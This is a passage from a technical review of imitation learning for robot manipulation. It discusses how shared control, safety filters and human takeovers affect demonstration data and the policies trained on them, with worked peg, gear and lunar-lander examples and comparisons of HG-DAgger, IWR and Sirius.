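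Haptic shared control avoids the choice between recording the operator's command and recording the executed action, because the two are the same. The assistant applies forces to the handle in the operator's hand, and the operator can give way or resist. Zeestraten and colleagues note that the handle and the robot then move together, whereas blending the operator's and assistant's commands after the interface separates them. However, a log of positions alone doesn't show how much of the movement came from the assistant.

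Laboratories can also retrain the assistant on the blended actions. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition*, use a diffusion model, a network that generates an action by removing random noise step by step. They add noise to the operator's command and the network removes it. Adding more noise gives the network more influence over the final action. They then retrain the network on the resulting demonstrations, so each new assistant learns partly from the previous one's output. Amirshirzad and colleagues added either three shared demonstrations or three purely human ones to the training data. The assistant's commands agreed better with the operator's after training with the shared ones. With one operator and ten trials per version, this result is only suggestive, and it doesn't measure how well the assistant would perform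 alone.

### When the learner can't see the reason for a correction

In the overshoot example, the learner can work out the correct action from its own camera image. Now suppose the operator brings the peg down and the hole turns out to be 1 mm to the right half the time and 1 mm to the left the other half. The assistant has the exact position and corrects by +1 or −1 mm. The learner's camera is too coarse to show the difference, so it gets the same image with two different labels. If it minimises squared error, it looks for the action $a$ with the smallest

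$$\tfrac12(a-1)^2+\tfrac12(a+1)^2=a^2+1$$

which is $a=0$. The peg goes straight down and misses every time. More demonstrations only make the learner surer of the average.

A policy that samples from the recorded actions succeeds in half its attempts, because it moves right half the time and left half the time regardless of where the hole is. Its expected squared error is 2, compared with 1 for the policy that never succeeds, so choosing between them by prediction error would select the worse policy.

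The ranking can reverse if the image contains a partial clue. Suppose the peg enters if it is within half a millimetre of the centre, and the clue indicates the correct side 90% of the time. The squared-error learner then moves 0.8 mm towards the likelier side, which is close enough to succeed in 90% of attempts. The sampling policy picks the likelier side only 90% of the time, so it succeeds in $0.9^2+0.1^2=82\%$ of attempts. The average lands close enough only if the clue is at least 75% reliable.

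How much the learner can see therefore depends on the cameras and their resolution. Sha and colleagues' assistant receives object positions that a program estimates from an external camera, while the policies they later train on the demonstrations work from images. The learner has to extract the positions from those images, whereas a separate sensor reading would be hidden from it. Smith and colleagues trained on images 128 pixels wide. If such an image covers half a metre of table, each pixel spans about 4 mm, and a 1 mm offset changes little more than the shading at the edge of the peg.

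### A push towards a wall

A safety filter raises the same labeling question. Suppose the gripper is 4 mm from a wall and the operator commands a 10 mm move towards it. If the filter enforces a 2 mm margin, the robot moves only 2 mm.

A learner trained on the operator's commands drives into the wall unless the same filter stops it, and it relies on the filter every time it comes near. A learner trained on the executed actions learns to slow down and stop at the margin. The filter's own output can't provide labels for most of the attempt, because a filter that replaces commands outputs nothing until it detects a danger. A learner trained on only those few steps would learn how to stop but not how to do the task.

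Recording the executed action can cause problems when the assistant corrects the operator as little as possible. Schaff and Walter train their assistant to make the smallest correction that still satisfies a constraint, such as not crashing. Otherwise, it could avoid every collision by cancelling all the operator's commands. But when a filter enforces a hard limit, the smallest correction leaves the robot exactly at that limit. If a learner copies these actions with small errors in both directions, about half of its errors will take it past the limit, into states that the filter kept out of the data.

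The second weakness appears when the filter depends on a sensor that the learner lacks. Suppose the wall is glass and only a distance sensor detects it. The same camera image is then paired with a 2 mm move when the glass is there and a 10 mm move when it isn't. If the two cases are equally common, a squared-error learner moves 6 mm, which is 2 mm more than the space available when the glass is there. This follows from the training formula and the geometry, but only experiments can show how often trained policies fail this way.

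### What is missing from the observation

The coarse camera and the glass wall have the same structure. The recorded action depends on the observation $o$ and on something else, $z$, that the learner doesn't receive. The best it can learn is the mixture

$$p(a\mid o)=\sum_z p(a\mid o,z)\,p(z\mid o)$$

With an assistant in the loop, $z$ has two main sources. One is the operator's goal. If a base has two identical holes and a supervisor tells the operator which to use, the pegs in the log go left or right for no visible reason. Schaff and Walter, like Sha and colleagues, treat the goal as hidden from the assistant too, so the assistant can infer it only from the operator's commands. The other is the assistant's extra information, such as exact object positions, contact forces or distances.

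A laboratory can record the goal, train the policy on it as an input, and have someone supply it when the policy runs. A sensor reading can also serve as an input, but only if the deployed robot has that sensor. If it doesn't, the laboratory can restrict the assistant to what the learner will be able to see, though this makes the assistant weaker.

### Causal confusion

A learner can also go wrong because its input contains too much information. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy trained on images that include the dashboard learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded actions very well, since the light and braking nearly always coincide, but on the road it has no cue to start braking. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has to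 base its braking on the pedestrian in front of the car. Causal confusion means relying on something that accompanies the expert's action instead of the action's cause.

In an experiment in a realistic driving game, one policy received the car's recent path and another did not. The policy with the history predicted held-out demonstrations better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). When it drove, however, it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and collided more often (6.5 times against 3.4), though collision counts varied widely between runs.

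An assistant can add such misleading signals. If a lamp on the robot lights up whenever the safety filter acts, a learner trained on executed actions can learn to stop when the lamp is lit. If the filter is then removed, the lamp never lights and the learner loses its cue to stop. The previous action is a subtler signal. Policies that see several past observations can lower their training loss by repeating the last movement, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) treats as a widespread form of the problem. Smoothed blending should make this easier. Smith and colleagues carry over half of each step's share from the step before, so that the operator has time to react, and their learners see the last two or three observations. Their policies could therefore have copied the previous movement, but whether they did is unknown.

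de Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, and then find out which subset to keep. Either the robot tries out different subsets and records its total reward, or an expert labels the states on which the subsets disagree most. In their tests the first method recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts on two simple control tasks. But the inputs have to be separate quantities to begin with. When they scrambled the inputs of one task by a fixed rotation, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert labels. Expert labels didn't help on Atari games, and all the tests used signals that they had added on purpose.

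Later methods need less access to the robot or the expert. The copycat paper's method uses only recorded data, but this works only because it assumes in advance that the previous action is the source of the problem. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) identifies inputs to mask by varying the starting state, without expert labels or rewards. It proves that under certain assumptions the method never masks a true cause, and applies the method to two small control systems. Since all these remedies work by ignoring inputs, they might solve the problem with the lamp, but they can't supply the missing position of the hole.

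### Self-delusion

Missing information causes a further problem if the policy has a memory. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, give the example of two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings that leave out this knowledge correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks a box at random, treats the choice as if the expert had made it, and predicts the prize with certainty, although the true probability is one half. Ortega and colleagues call this error self-delusion.

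The error lies in one factor of a calculation. Let $\theta$ be the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what happens next. For an expert's action, the correct update is

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

For the model's own action, the middle factor has to go, because the action was chosen without knowledge of $\theta$ and carries no evidence about it:

$$P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

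The notation $\mathrm{do}(a)$ marks an action set from outside the expert's usual chain of causes.

In the example where the hole lies 1 mm to the left or right, a sampling policy might move right and jam the peg. Under the second formula, the jam rules out the right side, so the policy next moves left and the peg goes in. Under the first formula, the policy's own move has already ruled out the left side, because the assistant never moved right when the hole was on the left. The jam then rules out the right side too, leaving no possible location. A real network will still output an action, but the demonstrations give it no guidance, since none of them contains a jam after a correction.

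Ortega and colleagues give a less extreme example in which a model imitates an expert who plays five slot machines and favours the best one. In one run of 20 rounds, the version that treated its own choices as evidence played the wrong machine 19 times. The corrected version tried several machines and settled mostly on the best one in all three runs shown.

Ortega and colleagues propose counterfactual teaching, which resembles DAgger, with an expert who has the hidden information labelling the states that the learner reaches. They argue that hidden information makes these labels necessary however good the learner is and however much data it has, whereas with covariate shift alone the labels matter less as the learner gets more accurate. They left learning from recordings alone as an open problem, because even with a log of every possible sequence, a learner can't identify the hidden cause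 without further assumptions. They also expect the effect to be negligible where observations largely reveal the hidden facts, as a sharp enough camera would with the hole.

Because the assistant with access to the hidden information is a program, a laboratory can use it to label the states the learner reaches, an option missing from most imitation learning. The learner moves the peg, and the assistant runs on each state with the learner's command as its input. The laboratory stores the corrected command as the label without executing it. This method needs accurate object positions only during training, but the assistant's corrections must be good in the states the learner reaches, including those where the peg is already jammed on the wrong side of the hole.

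## How assistance changes demonstrations and the policies trained on them

An assistant can improve a laboratory's training data by helping operators record more successful attempts per hour and by making each successful attempt more useful to a learner. Sha and colleagues tested both effects on a gear-meshing task, using the same robot arm and the same kind of additive assistant as for the peg.

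### The gear-meshing comparison

In this task the robot must pick up a gear, slide it onto a shaft and mesh it with its neighbours. The operators were novices who had each recorded fewer than 20 trajectories by remote control before the study. After five minutes of practice with each method, each operator made ten attempts with direct control and ten with the assistant, alternating between the two. The gear started in a random place each time.

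Sha and colleagues randomly selected five of these participants and trained diffusion policies on their successful demonstrations. In one comparison, the two methods' datasets came from the same number of attempts, so the method with more successes supplied more data. In the other, the datasets contained the same number of successes. They tested each policy 20 times.

| Training data | Gear grasped | Gear inserted |
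|---|---|---|
| Equal attempts, direct control | 7 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Equal attempts, assisted | 18 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Equal successes, direct control | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Equal successes, assisted | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |

The equal-attempts result is the useful one for a laboratory that pays for operator time, but it reflects both the quantity and the quality of the demonstrations. The last two rows provide the evidence on quality, and luck during testing is a poor explanation for those results. If both policies had the same chance of inserting the gear, a split as uneven as 9 to 0 would occur about once in 800 comparisons.

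Most of the difference between the two policies arises before insertion, when they grasp the gear. After grasping a gear, the policy trained on assisted data inserted it in 9 of 19 attempts, and the direct-control policy in none of 6. A policy with a 9-in-19 chance of success would still fail all six attempts about 2% of the time, so the evidence about insertion alone is weaker than it looks in the table. The large improvement in grasping is a little odd, because the assistant was meant to finish insertions. In the peg task, though, Sha and colleagues saw the assistant steady the fingers above the peg and leave the timing of the grasp to the operator. The same steadying above the gear would explain the improvement.

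They attribute the result to consistency. The assisted demonstrations were more alike in approach, alignment and timing of contact, while successful attempts under direct control often included large corrections, abrupt recoveries and accidental bumps. The assistant reduced what Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh call action divergence. The evidence is a set of overlaid images from sample attempts, with no measurement of how much the actions varied.

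The assistant also removed many recoveries from the data, though recoveries are what a cloned policy usually lacks. On this task, consistency evidently mattered more than a novice's recoveries, but the tests began in much the same way as the demonstrations. The ranking might be different if someone nudged the gear during a test.

### What equal numbers of successes leave open

Two datasets with equal numbers of successes can still differ in which attempts succeeded. Under direct control, a novice probably succeeds most often when the gear lies in a convenient place. An assistant can help the novice succeed from awkward places too, so the assisted dataset may cover more of the table. That would help the policy regardless of how smooth the motions were. Selection could also favor the direct-control dataset, because it contains only the attempts that novices completed by themselves, which may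 be their best. Pairing demonstrations by operator and starting position would remove most of this selection bias.

The two modes also used different software between the teacher arm and the robot. In direct control, the robot's joints copied the teacher arm's joint angles. In assisted mode, a program calculated the position of the teacher arm's hand, added the correction, and solved for joint angles that would bring the robot's hand to the corrected position. A third mode, using the assisted mode's software with the correction set to zero, would have shown how much the assistant itself contributed.

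Each row of the table describes a policy trained on recordings from five novices, who made at most 50 attempts per method. Twenty tests give a fair idea of how good that policy is, but they don't show how much the result would change with five other novices, let alone with experienced operators.

### Similar quality in less time

Luo and colleagues, whose assistant removes noise from the operator's command, found almost no difference in quality, possibly because the operators were experienced. Using a simulated five-fingered hand, the researchers compared 40 demonstrations by a person alone with a mixture of 10 by a person alone and 30 under shared control. Diffusion policies trained on the two datasets succeeded in 73% and 76% of attempts at moving an object into a container, 77% and 78% at opening a door, and 88% and 89% at hammering a nail. On a real arm with a gripper, with smaller datasets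 for some tasks, diffusion policies trained on purely human data succeeded in 42 of 60 tests over three tasks and those trained on mixtures in 37 of 60, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In simulation, the human data came from an expert operator who, according to Luo and colleagues, could match the success rate and speed of assisted collection without help. An assistant has little to add to movements that are already consistent, so the two studies don't contradict each other. However, their tasks, robots and assistants also differed, and neither study trained policies on assisted and unaided data from both novices and experts.

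The choice of learner also mattered. With mostly shared-control data, a simple network trained on squared error improved from 22% to 57% at opening the door and from 30% to 50% at moving the object, but hardly changed at hammering (39% and 40%). Such a network averages conflicting actions, while a diffusion policy can represent several of them, so more consistent data would plausibly help the simple network more.

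The assistant's clearest benefit was speed. In a study with ten participants, those who began without help recorded 176 successful attempts per hour at moving the object, then 320 with the assistant. Their average attempt fell from 378 steps to 219. With four volunteers on the real arm, the gain was smaller, from 121 to 151 successes per hour. According to *Stiffness Copilot* (2026), other systems also retrain the assistant on the demonstrations it helped to record and gradually give it more autonomy.

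*PATO* (Dass, Pertsch and colleagues, 2022) saved time by letting one person run several robots. A policy controls each robot through familiar parts of the task and signals the operator when either of two measures shows high uncertainty. The first measure compares the actions proposed by several networks trained on the same data from different starting weights. Strong disagreement among them indicates an unfamiliar state. The second compares several possible subgoals proposed by another network. If these lie far apart, the state is familiar but the operator has to choose what to do next.

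Dass and colleagues tested the system with ten participants, who used it to stack blocks with four simulated robots. In four minutes they collected 28 demonstrations on average, compared with 11 when using one robot without assistance. Policies trained by behaviour cloning succeeded 56.8% of the time with the 28 demonstrations and 34.6% with the 11. Training on 28 demonstrations from a single robot, which took about ten minutes to record, gave a success rate of 61.0%. The four-point difference between this and the four-robot result is smaller than the spread reported for either figure (13 and 9 points). The system therefore gave a large improvement for the same operator time, but no visible improvement for the same number of demonstrations.

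A badly timed assistant can make demonstrations worse. Dass and colleagues also tested their system without the uncertainty signals. The policy then continued when it should have stopped to let the operator choose, and operators had to correct it. Demonstrations averaged 375 steps, compared with 322 for the full system. All of those attempts counted as demonstrations, including the wrong turns.

Amirshirzad and colleagues asked whether shared demonstrations make a better assistant. After they retrained the assistant on them, the operator's share of control fell slightly. However, their training program drew more often on demonstrations that kept well clear of the obstacles. If the shared demonstrations had wider clearance than the purely human ones, that alone could have given them more influence on the retrained assistant.

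### Assistance that stays and assistance that goes

The selection problem in the gear study comes from recording new attempts under each method. Van Haastregt, Orthmann and colleagues avoided it in *Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2025) by editing existing demonstrations. They took 200 demonstrations of robomimic's Square task by experienced operators and replayed each in simulation until the robot had grasped the nut. An automatic movement then carried the nut to a fixed position above the peg, and the operator's recorded insertion followed. The 165 replays that still succeeded became the assisted dataset.

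A policy that saw only images from the robot's wrist camera succeeded in 37.2% of attempts after training on the original demonstrations and 53.1% after training on the edited ones. These figures cover three training runs with 500 tests each, so they are much more reliable than the gear result. The editing began only after the grasp, and the gain came there, as expected. Both policies failed to lift the nut about equally often (20.7% and 22.5%), but in attempts where the nut was lifted, success rose from 46.9% to 68.5%.

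The 16-point gain reflects both better demonstrations and a better-equipped robot, because the trained policy still uses the assistance. Along with its ordinary actions, it outputs a signal that triggers the same automatic movement.

Van Haastregt and colleagues separated the two on a real robot. The task was to unscrew a cap, which takes several turns of the wrist, and operators recorded demonstrations using an automatic unscrewing routine. The researchers then trained two policies on essentially the same motions. The policy that could trigger the routine succeeded in 14 of 21 attempts, and the policy that had to reproduce the turns itself succeeded in 8. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about one time in eight, but the failures had a recognisable cause. The policy without the routine often lifted too early because a closed cap looks just like a cap that has turned once.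 The routine counts its turns, but the count is missing from the camera image, much as the exact position of the hole was missing in the peg task.

In *NestDex*, by contrast, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed the assistant after collecting the demonstrations. The operator moves the arm while a learned policy moves the robot's fingers, and a small lever controls how far the fingers proceed through a movement such as a grasp. If the grasp goes wrong, the operator can run it backwards and try again. The recorded demonstrations then train a separate policy that controls arm and hand together.

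This arrangement is more likely to work without the assistant because little is hidden from the learner. The finger policy acts on the positions of the finger joints and the effort they exert. The learner receives both, along with a wrist-camera image, but it sees only the latest reading, while the finger policy sees several recent ones. Zhao and colleagues report that assistance made collection quicker and more reliable, and their learned policies could pick up a wooden carrot with tongs and carry two blocks at once. Their evaluation tests whether assisted demonstrations are good enough to train an autonomous policy, not whether they are better than unaided ones.

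### A lunar lander with a safety filter

A safety filter also changes how people perform a task. In *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, Broad, Murphey and Argall had 20 participants fly a simulated lunar lander across a finishing line. The lander has a main thruster and side thrusters, and it tips over easily. The three environments were open space, a screen with obstacles moving across it, and a narrow gap between two fixed obstacles, which was the hardest. In each environment, every participant made ten attempts with the filter and ten without.

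The filter works as follows:

1. An automatic controller calculates the command that would best keep the lander upright, slow and away from the nearest obstacle.
2. If the lander is closer to an obstacle than a set distance, this command replaces the participant's.
3. Otherwise, the program compares the two commands and either passes the participant's command through or blocks it.

The controller has no information about the finish line. If it flew the lander alone, it would just hover somewhere safe. Even so, it clearly affected the successful demonstrations, whose averages changed as follows when the filter was on.

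| Environment | Duration (seconds) | Final speed (metres per second) | Final tilt (degrees) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 15.5 → 27.0 | 23.6 → 7.9 | 45.5 → 2.7 |
| Moving obstacles | 18.6 → 30.0 | 23.8 → 9.6 | 79.5 → 6.4 |
| Narrow gap | 22.4 → 30.4 | 14.5 → 7.9 | 39.6 → 3.5 |

The lander covered about the same distance with or without assistance, so participants mainly flew more slowly and finished upright. Both changes follow from the controller's cost function, which penalises speed and tilt, and a learner will copy them along with the route. Many owners would welcome the upright finish, but the slowness can be a drawback. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, slow demonstrations led to policies that ran out of time. At a fixed recording rate, the open-space demonstrations also have 1.7 times as many steps, and Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh's bound on drift grows in proportion to the number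 of steps if the error per step stays the same.

The narrow-gap comparison has its own selection problem. Of the ten participants who started without the filter, none got through the gap unaided. The ten who started with the filter later succeeded in 18% of their unaided attempts. The unaided figures in the last row therefore come from about 18 successful flights, all by people who had already practiced with the filter.

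### What happened without the filter

Broad and colleagues trained a neural network on the successful filtered demonstrations. In the flights they show, the network avoided both moving and fixed obstacles with the filter on. When they switched the filter off in the narrow gap, the network could not avoid the obstacles.

The likely reason is that the demonstrations contained no seriously dangerous states or recoveries from them, because the filter intervened before the lander got too close or too fast. They did include the filter's corrections, but only from milder situations.

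Suppose the filter takes over 3 metres from a wall, and its earlier blocking has kept the lander's speed there to 2 metres per second. Braking at 1 metre per second squared, the lander stops after 2 metres. When the learner flies alone, small errors bring it to the same point at 3 metres per second. Even if it copies the recorded braking perfectly, it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so it hits the wall. It would have had to brake earlier or harder, and no demonstration shows that at this speed.

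This is an unusual form of covariate shift. An unaided expert avoids dangerous states through skill, but occasional mistakes still put a few of them in the data. A good filter keeps even those out, so the better it works during collection, the less the data contain about what to do without it.

The experiment doesn't prove this explanation. Broad and colleagues illustrate the policy's performance with ten successful flights per environment, but they trained no policy on unfiltered demonstrations for comparison. They would have had few to train on in the narrow gap. A policy cloned from unaided flights might well hit the obstacles too, because people also find the gap hard. The result shows that this policy depended on the filter, but not how much of that dependence came from filtering the data. Researchers could test this by training policies on demonstrations collected with filters that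 intervene at different distances, then flying every policy with the filter off.

### Keeping the filter

Broad and colleagues reply that the filter should stay on when the policy runs. The learned policy takes the participant's place, and the same filter passes, blocks or replaces its commands. This prevents collisions and keeps the lander in states like those in the demonstrations, where the network's predictions are more reliable. The filter also corrects mistakes within a few steps, so the added loss from a single mistake, $u$ in Ross and colleagues' bound, stays small.

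For a machine that works near people, this is a sensible answer, and few engineers would remove a working safety filter just to test whether the policy works without it. But the filter needs a model of how the machine moves and the position of the nearest obstacle at every moment. In the simulator that position is exact, whereas a real robot has to estimate it from its sensors. If the sensors miss an obstacle, both the filter and the policy fail, because the policy has never learned to handle such a case.

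Keeping the filter also makes the policy harder to evaluate. A policy that steers toward a wall every minute can have the same collision record as one that never does, because the filter prevents the collisions. Counting how often the filter intervenes would distinguish the two. Any change to the filter also makes the policy's operating conditions differ from those it trained under. If an engineer reduces the safety margin to speed up the machine, the policy will reach states closer to obstacles than any in its training data.

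Broad and colleagues point out that an overly strict filter can stop an operator from carrying out the intended movement. A person notices when a command is blocked and tries another way, but a policy can get stuck, because a network that maps the current state to an action will tend to repeat the same command for as long as the state stays the same.

They suggest that future work use filtered demonstrations as a starting point for policies that don't need continued assistance. In a simulator, a laboratory can also run the safety controller from states that the filter would never have allowed, and add its recoveries to the training set. These would teach the learner how to get out of danger but not how to reach the finishing line, because the controller is designed only to maintain safety.

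### How operators adapt

Every comparison so far assumes that the operator sends the same commands with and without assistance. Sha and colleagues name this assumption as a limitation of their work.

The assumption is built into their assistant's training. In simulation, the assistant practised with a stand-in for the operator, a program that searched less than five minutes of recordings of real remote control for similar moments and replayed short stretches of the commands with some noise. The assistant therefore learned to correct someone who behaves like the person in those recordings. The pair reached a progress score of 0.81 out of 1 at screwing a nut onto a bolt, but the score was 0.21 when the stand-in was instead a network trained to imitate a person's commands. On gear meshing, the same swap made little difference (1.00 and 0.97). The drop on the nut task shows that the assistant's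 value on a delicate task depends heavily on who sends the commands. It doesn't measure human adaptation, because the network was a very poor operator to begin with, scoring only 0.03 on the nut without help.

In the user study, participants had written instructions to adapt to the assistant. When it was on, they were to concentrate on coarse movements and leave local errors in position and orientation to the machine. With direct control, they were responsible for the whole task. The difference between the resulting demonstrations therefore includes the effects of both the instructions and the assistant's corrections.

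Some systems respond to the operator's behaviour in a way that can reinforce it. Luo and colleagues offer an automatic setting for the assistant's influence,

$$\gamma=\tfrac12(1+\cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the operator's last command and the action the robot actually carried out. If the two point the same way, $\gamma$ is 1 and the assistant has full control. If they are at right angles, $\gamma$ is one half. The idea is that agreement means the assistant has understood the operator correctly. But an operator who gets tired and simply follows the robot's movements with his or her hand will also produce close agreement. The assistant's influence then rises, and the demonstration becomes mostly its own work. If the laboratory retrains the assistant on that recording, the passive operator's agreement counts as teaching.

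Operators may also stop watching the robot. In a study with a real robot arm, Dass and colleagues gave 16 participants a simple puzzle to work on whenever the robot didn't need them. Participants could see either the puzzle or the robot's camera feed, but not both at once. They completed 15.9 puzzles on average with the assistive policy and 0.25 without it. The system was meant to free their attention, and it also shortened demonstrations from 110 seconds to 85. But the recordings include stretches of robot behaviour that no one saw, so later users of the dataset would be wrong to assume that a human approved that behaviour.

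Whether assistance makes people better or worse at working alone is unclear. In the lander study, participants who flew unaided after using the filter succeeded in 46% of attempts, compared with 34% for those who flew unaided first. Broad and colleagues see this as evidence that the filter is a good training aid, but the higher-scoring group had practiced more, and the study doesn't compare filtered practice with the same amount of unaided practice.

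Luo and colleagues' results suggest the opposite. Half of their ten participants worked alone first, and half used the assistant first. When working alone, those who had used the assistant first succeeded less often in all three tasks: 45% of attempts compared with 52% at moving the object, 53% compared with 62% at opening the door, and 34% compared with 42% at hammering. With five people per group, this may only reflect who was in which group. But a filter and an assistant could plausibly have opposite effects. The lander's filter blocked dangerous commands but left the flying to the participants, so they could learn from their attempts, whereas the robot hand's assistant took over the fine control that participants would later need.

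This possibility also affects the gear-meshing result. Sha and colleagues had each participant alternate between assisted and direct attempts so that practice would benefit both methods equally, but alternating also allows habits to carry over. A novice who has just let the assistant line up the gear may aim less carefully on the next, unassisted attempt, which would make the direct-control demonstrations worse than those of someone who had never had help. Using separate groups of operators for the two methods would rule this out, although it would take more people to average out differences in skill between the groups.

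## What human takeovers of a running policy teach

When an operator watches a policy and takes over only if something goes wrong, either the operator or the policy controls each step, and the log shows when control changed hands. Researchers don't have to choose between the operator's command and the executed action, as they would with blended control. The timing of a takeover is also informative, because the operator had some reason to step in then and not earlier. Training methods differ in what they assume that reason to be.

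### Four parts of an episode

In the peg example, the policy moves 3 mm right instead of 2 mm at step 240 and hits the rim. The operator takes control for the next 30 steps, and then the policy resumes.

The operator could have stopped the policy during the early autonomous steps and didn't, which is weak evidence that it was doing well enough. The mistake is probably in the steps just before the takeover, but the log doesn't show which one, because people take time to notice. The corrections show what a person does in states the policy reached through its own errors, and ordinary demonstrations seldom contain such states. When the operator returns control, it shows that they expect the policy to cope from there. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes operators who move the arm to where the policy is likely to succeed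 and then let go. If the policy soon needs help again, the operator was too hopeful, and the last steps after the return of control should be treated like the steps before any other takeover.

This log doesn't contain the right action for step 240. The correction begins with the peg already on the rim, so the learner is shown how to lift the peg and search for the hole, but not the 2 mm move that would have made the search unnecessary. With DAgger, the expert would have provided that label. A learner trained on takeovers may therefore keep hitting the rim and only get better at recovering, unless the original demonstrations cover the approach well or the operator steps in before contact.

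### Three ways to weight the steps

The methods below all fit the same formula, a weighted version of behaviour cloning:

$$\hat{L}_w(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}w(c_t)\,\ell\big(\pi(o_t),a_t\big)$$

Here $c_t$ is the control class of step $t$ (autonomous, before a takeover, or corrective), $w$ is the weight for that class, and the weights average 1 over all $N$ steps.

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), short for human-gated DAgger, adds only the human's corrections to the initial demonstrations and discards everything the learner did. In the shared-control version of DAgger, a weighted coin toss decides at each step whether the person or the learner acts, so the car responds to the person's steering only some of the time. People experience this as a lag and tend to overcorrect, which makes their labels worse. In HG-DAgger, the person takes over at will and keeps full control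 until handing it back.

Discarding the learner's steps leaves nothing in the new data to keep the policy close to its old behaviour. Retraining can then change the policy everywhere, causing new mistakes in situations where nobody has corrected it. Intervention Weighted Regression (IWR), a method from Mandlekar and colleagues, is meant to prevent this. It keeps all the steps but draws half of each training batch from the corrections and half from the rest.

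Under IWR the learner still copies the mistakes that led to a takeover. Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, removed those steps in a system called Sirius. Their weight is

$$w(c)=\frac{P^*(c)}{P(c)}$$

where $P(c)$ is the share of class $c$ in the data and $P^*(c)$ is the share it should have in training. Corrections get a share of one half and the steps before a takeover get zero. Initial demonstrations form a class of their own and keep their natural share, and the other autonomous steps get what is left.

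Suppose an episode of 100 steps has 70 autonomous steps, 10 before a takeover and 20 corrective ones. IWR and Sirius both give each corrective step a weight of $0.5/0.2=2.5$, so that corrections make up 50% of training instead of 20%. The other half goes to the remaining 80 steps under IWR, but only to the 70 autonomous steps under Sirius, which leaves out the 10 before the takeover.

| Class | Steps | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
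|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 70 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.714 |
| Before the takeover | 10 | 0 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Corrective | 20 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Including the initial demonstrations changes the result. Mandlekar's and Liu's teams both ended a round of collection when the corrections reached about a third as many steps as the initial demonstrations. With 300 demonstration steps, that takes five episodes like this one, and training then divides as follows.

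| Class | Steps | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial demonstrations | 300 | 75% | 21% | 37.5% |
| Autonomous | 350 | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Before a takeover | 50 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Corrective | 100 | 25% | 50% | 50% |

HG-DAgger keeps only the corrections from the episodes, yet it gives corrections a smaller share of training than IWR or Sirius does. The main difference between IWR and Sirius is the share given to demonstrations, which is 16 percentage points higher in Sirius because IWR pools demonstrations with the robot's own steps. Sirius also drops the steps before a takeover, which looks like the main difference in the single episode but changes only 4% of the training.

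### What the methods achieved

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. A driver with a separate wheel and pedals took over by turning the wheel and gave control back by pressing a button, while a safety driver sat in the car. All the methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps and then added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the road test, the behaviour-cloning policy left the road six times and had one collision, the DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, and the HG-DAgger policy did neither. These counts are too small to rank DAgger and HG-DAgger, and Kelly and colleagues treat them as grounds for further testing. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the learner had more control, and Kelly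 and colleagues suspect that the perceived lag had begun to spoil the driver's labels.

Mandlekar and colleagues provide better evidence on weighting, because they also trained policies with different methods on the same recordings. Their simulated robot had to thread a rod through a ring or load a coffee machine. On threading, three rounds of takeovers raised success from 58.0% to 87.3% with IWR and to 75.3% with HG-DAgger, while the same amount of extra human control used for complete demonstrations raised it to 76.7%. On the coffee task, with three operators, success rose from 52.0% to 87.5% with IWR, 69.6% with HG-DAgger and 64.9% with complete demonstrations.

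They then applied IWR to the data that HG-DAgger had collected, and it reached 87.3% on threading and 85.6% on coffee. Both methods used the same recordings, so IWR's advantage over HG-DAgger came from how it used them in training. Keeping the robot's steps without raising the weight of the corrections gave 80.0% on the threading data. All these figures are averages of the best checkpoint from each of three training runs, so they overstate every method's performance.

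In Liu and colleagues' own comparison, Sirius beat the best earlier methods, including IWR, by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real robot. Success was highest when corrections made up half of the training, and it fell when the steps before a takeover counted as ordinary autonomous ones. In another test, the team capped the memory at 500 episodes and discarded those with the fewest takeovers first. On a nut-assembly task, this removed about 85% of the data without hurting performance. One operator supervised each task, so the best settings may partly reflect that operator's habits. Each real-robot figure comes from one training run and 32 trials.

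Wu, Shentu and colleagues (2025) later extended the approach to robots with two arms in *RoboCopilot*. In their system, the operator's teacher arms move along with the robot while the policy runs, so a takeover doesn't begin with a jump from one position to another. They used HG-DAgger's collection scheme for a task in which the robot carries an aluminium beam to a distant bin. With 20 recorded episodes, a policy trained on ordinary demonstrations succeeded in 58.3% of tests, and one trained from scratch on the takeover data succeeded in 91.7%. In a four-part kitchen task with 45 episodes, the corresponding rates for completing every part were 0% and 30%, even though people had driven the robot for only about half as many steps to collect the takeover data.

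The corrections account for only part of this benefit. Wu and colleagues noticed that operators who had watched the policy fail started the next episode from a position similar to the one that had caused the failure. Someone recording ordinary demonstrations could do the same after watching a few tests of the policy.

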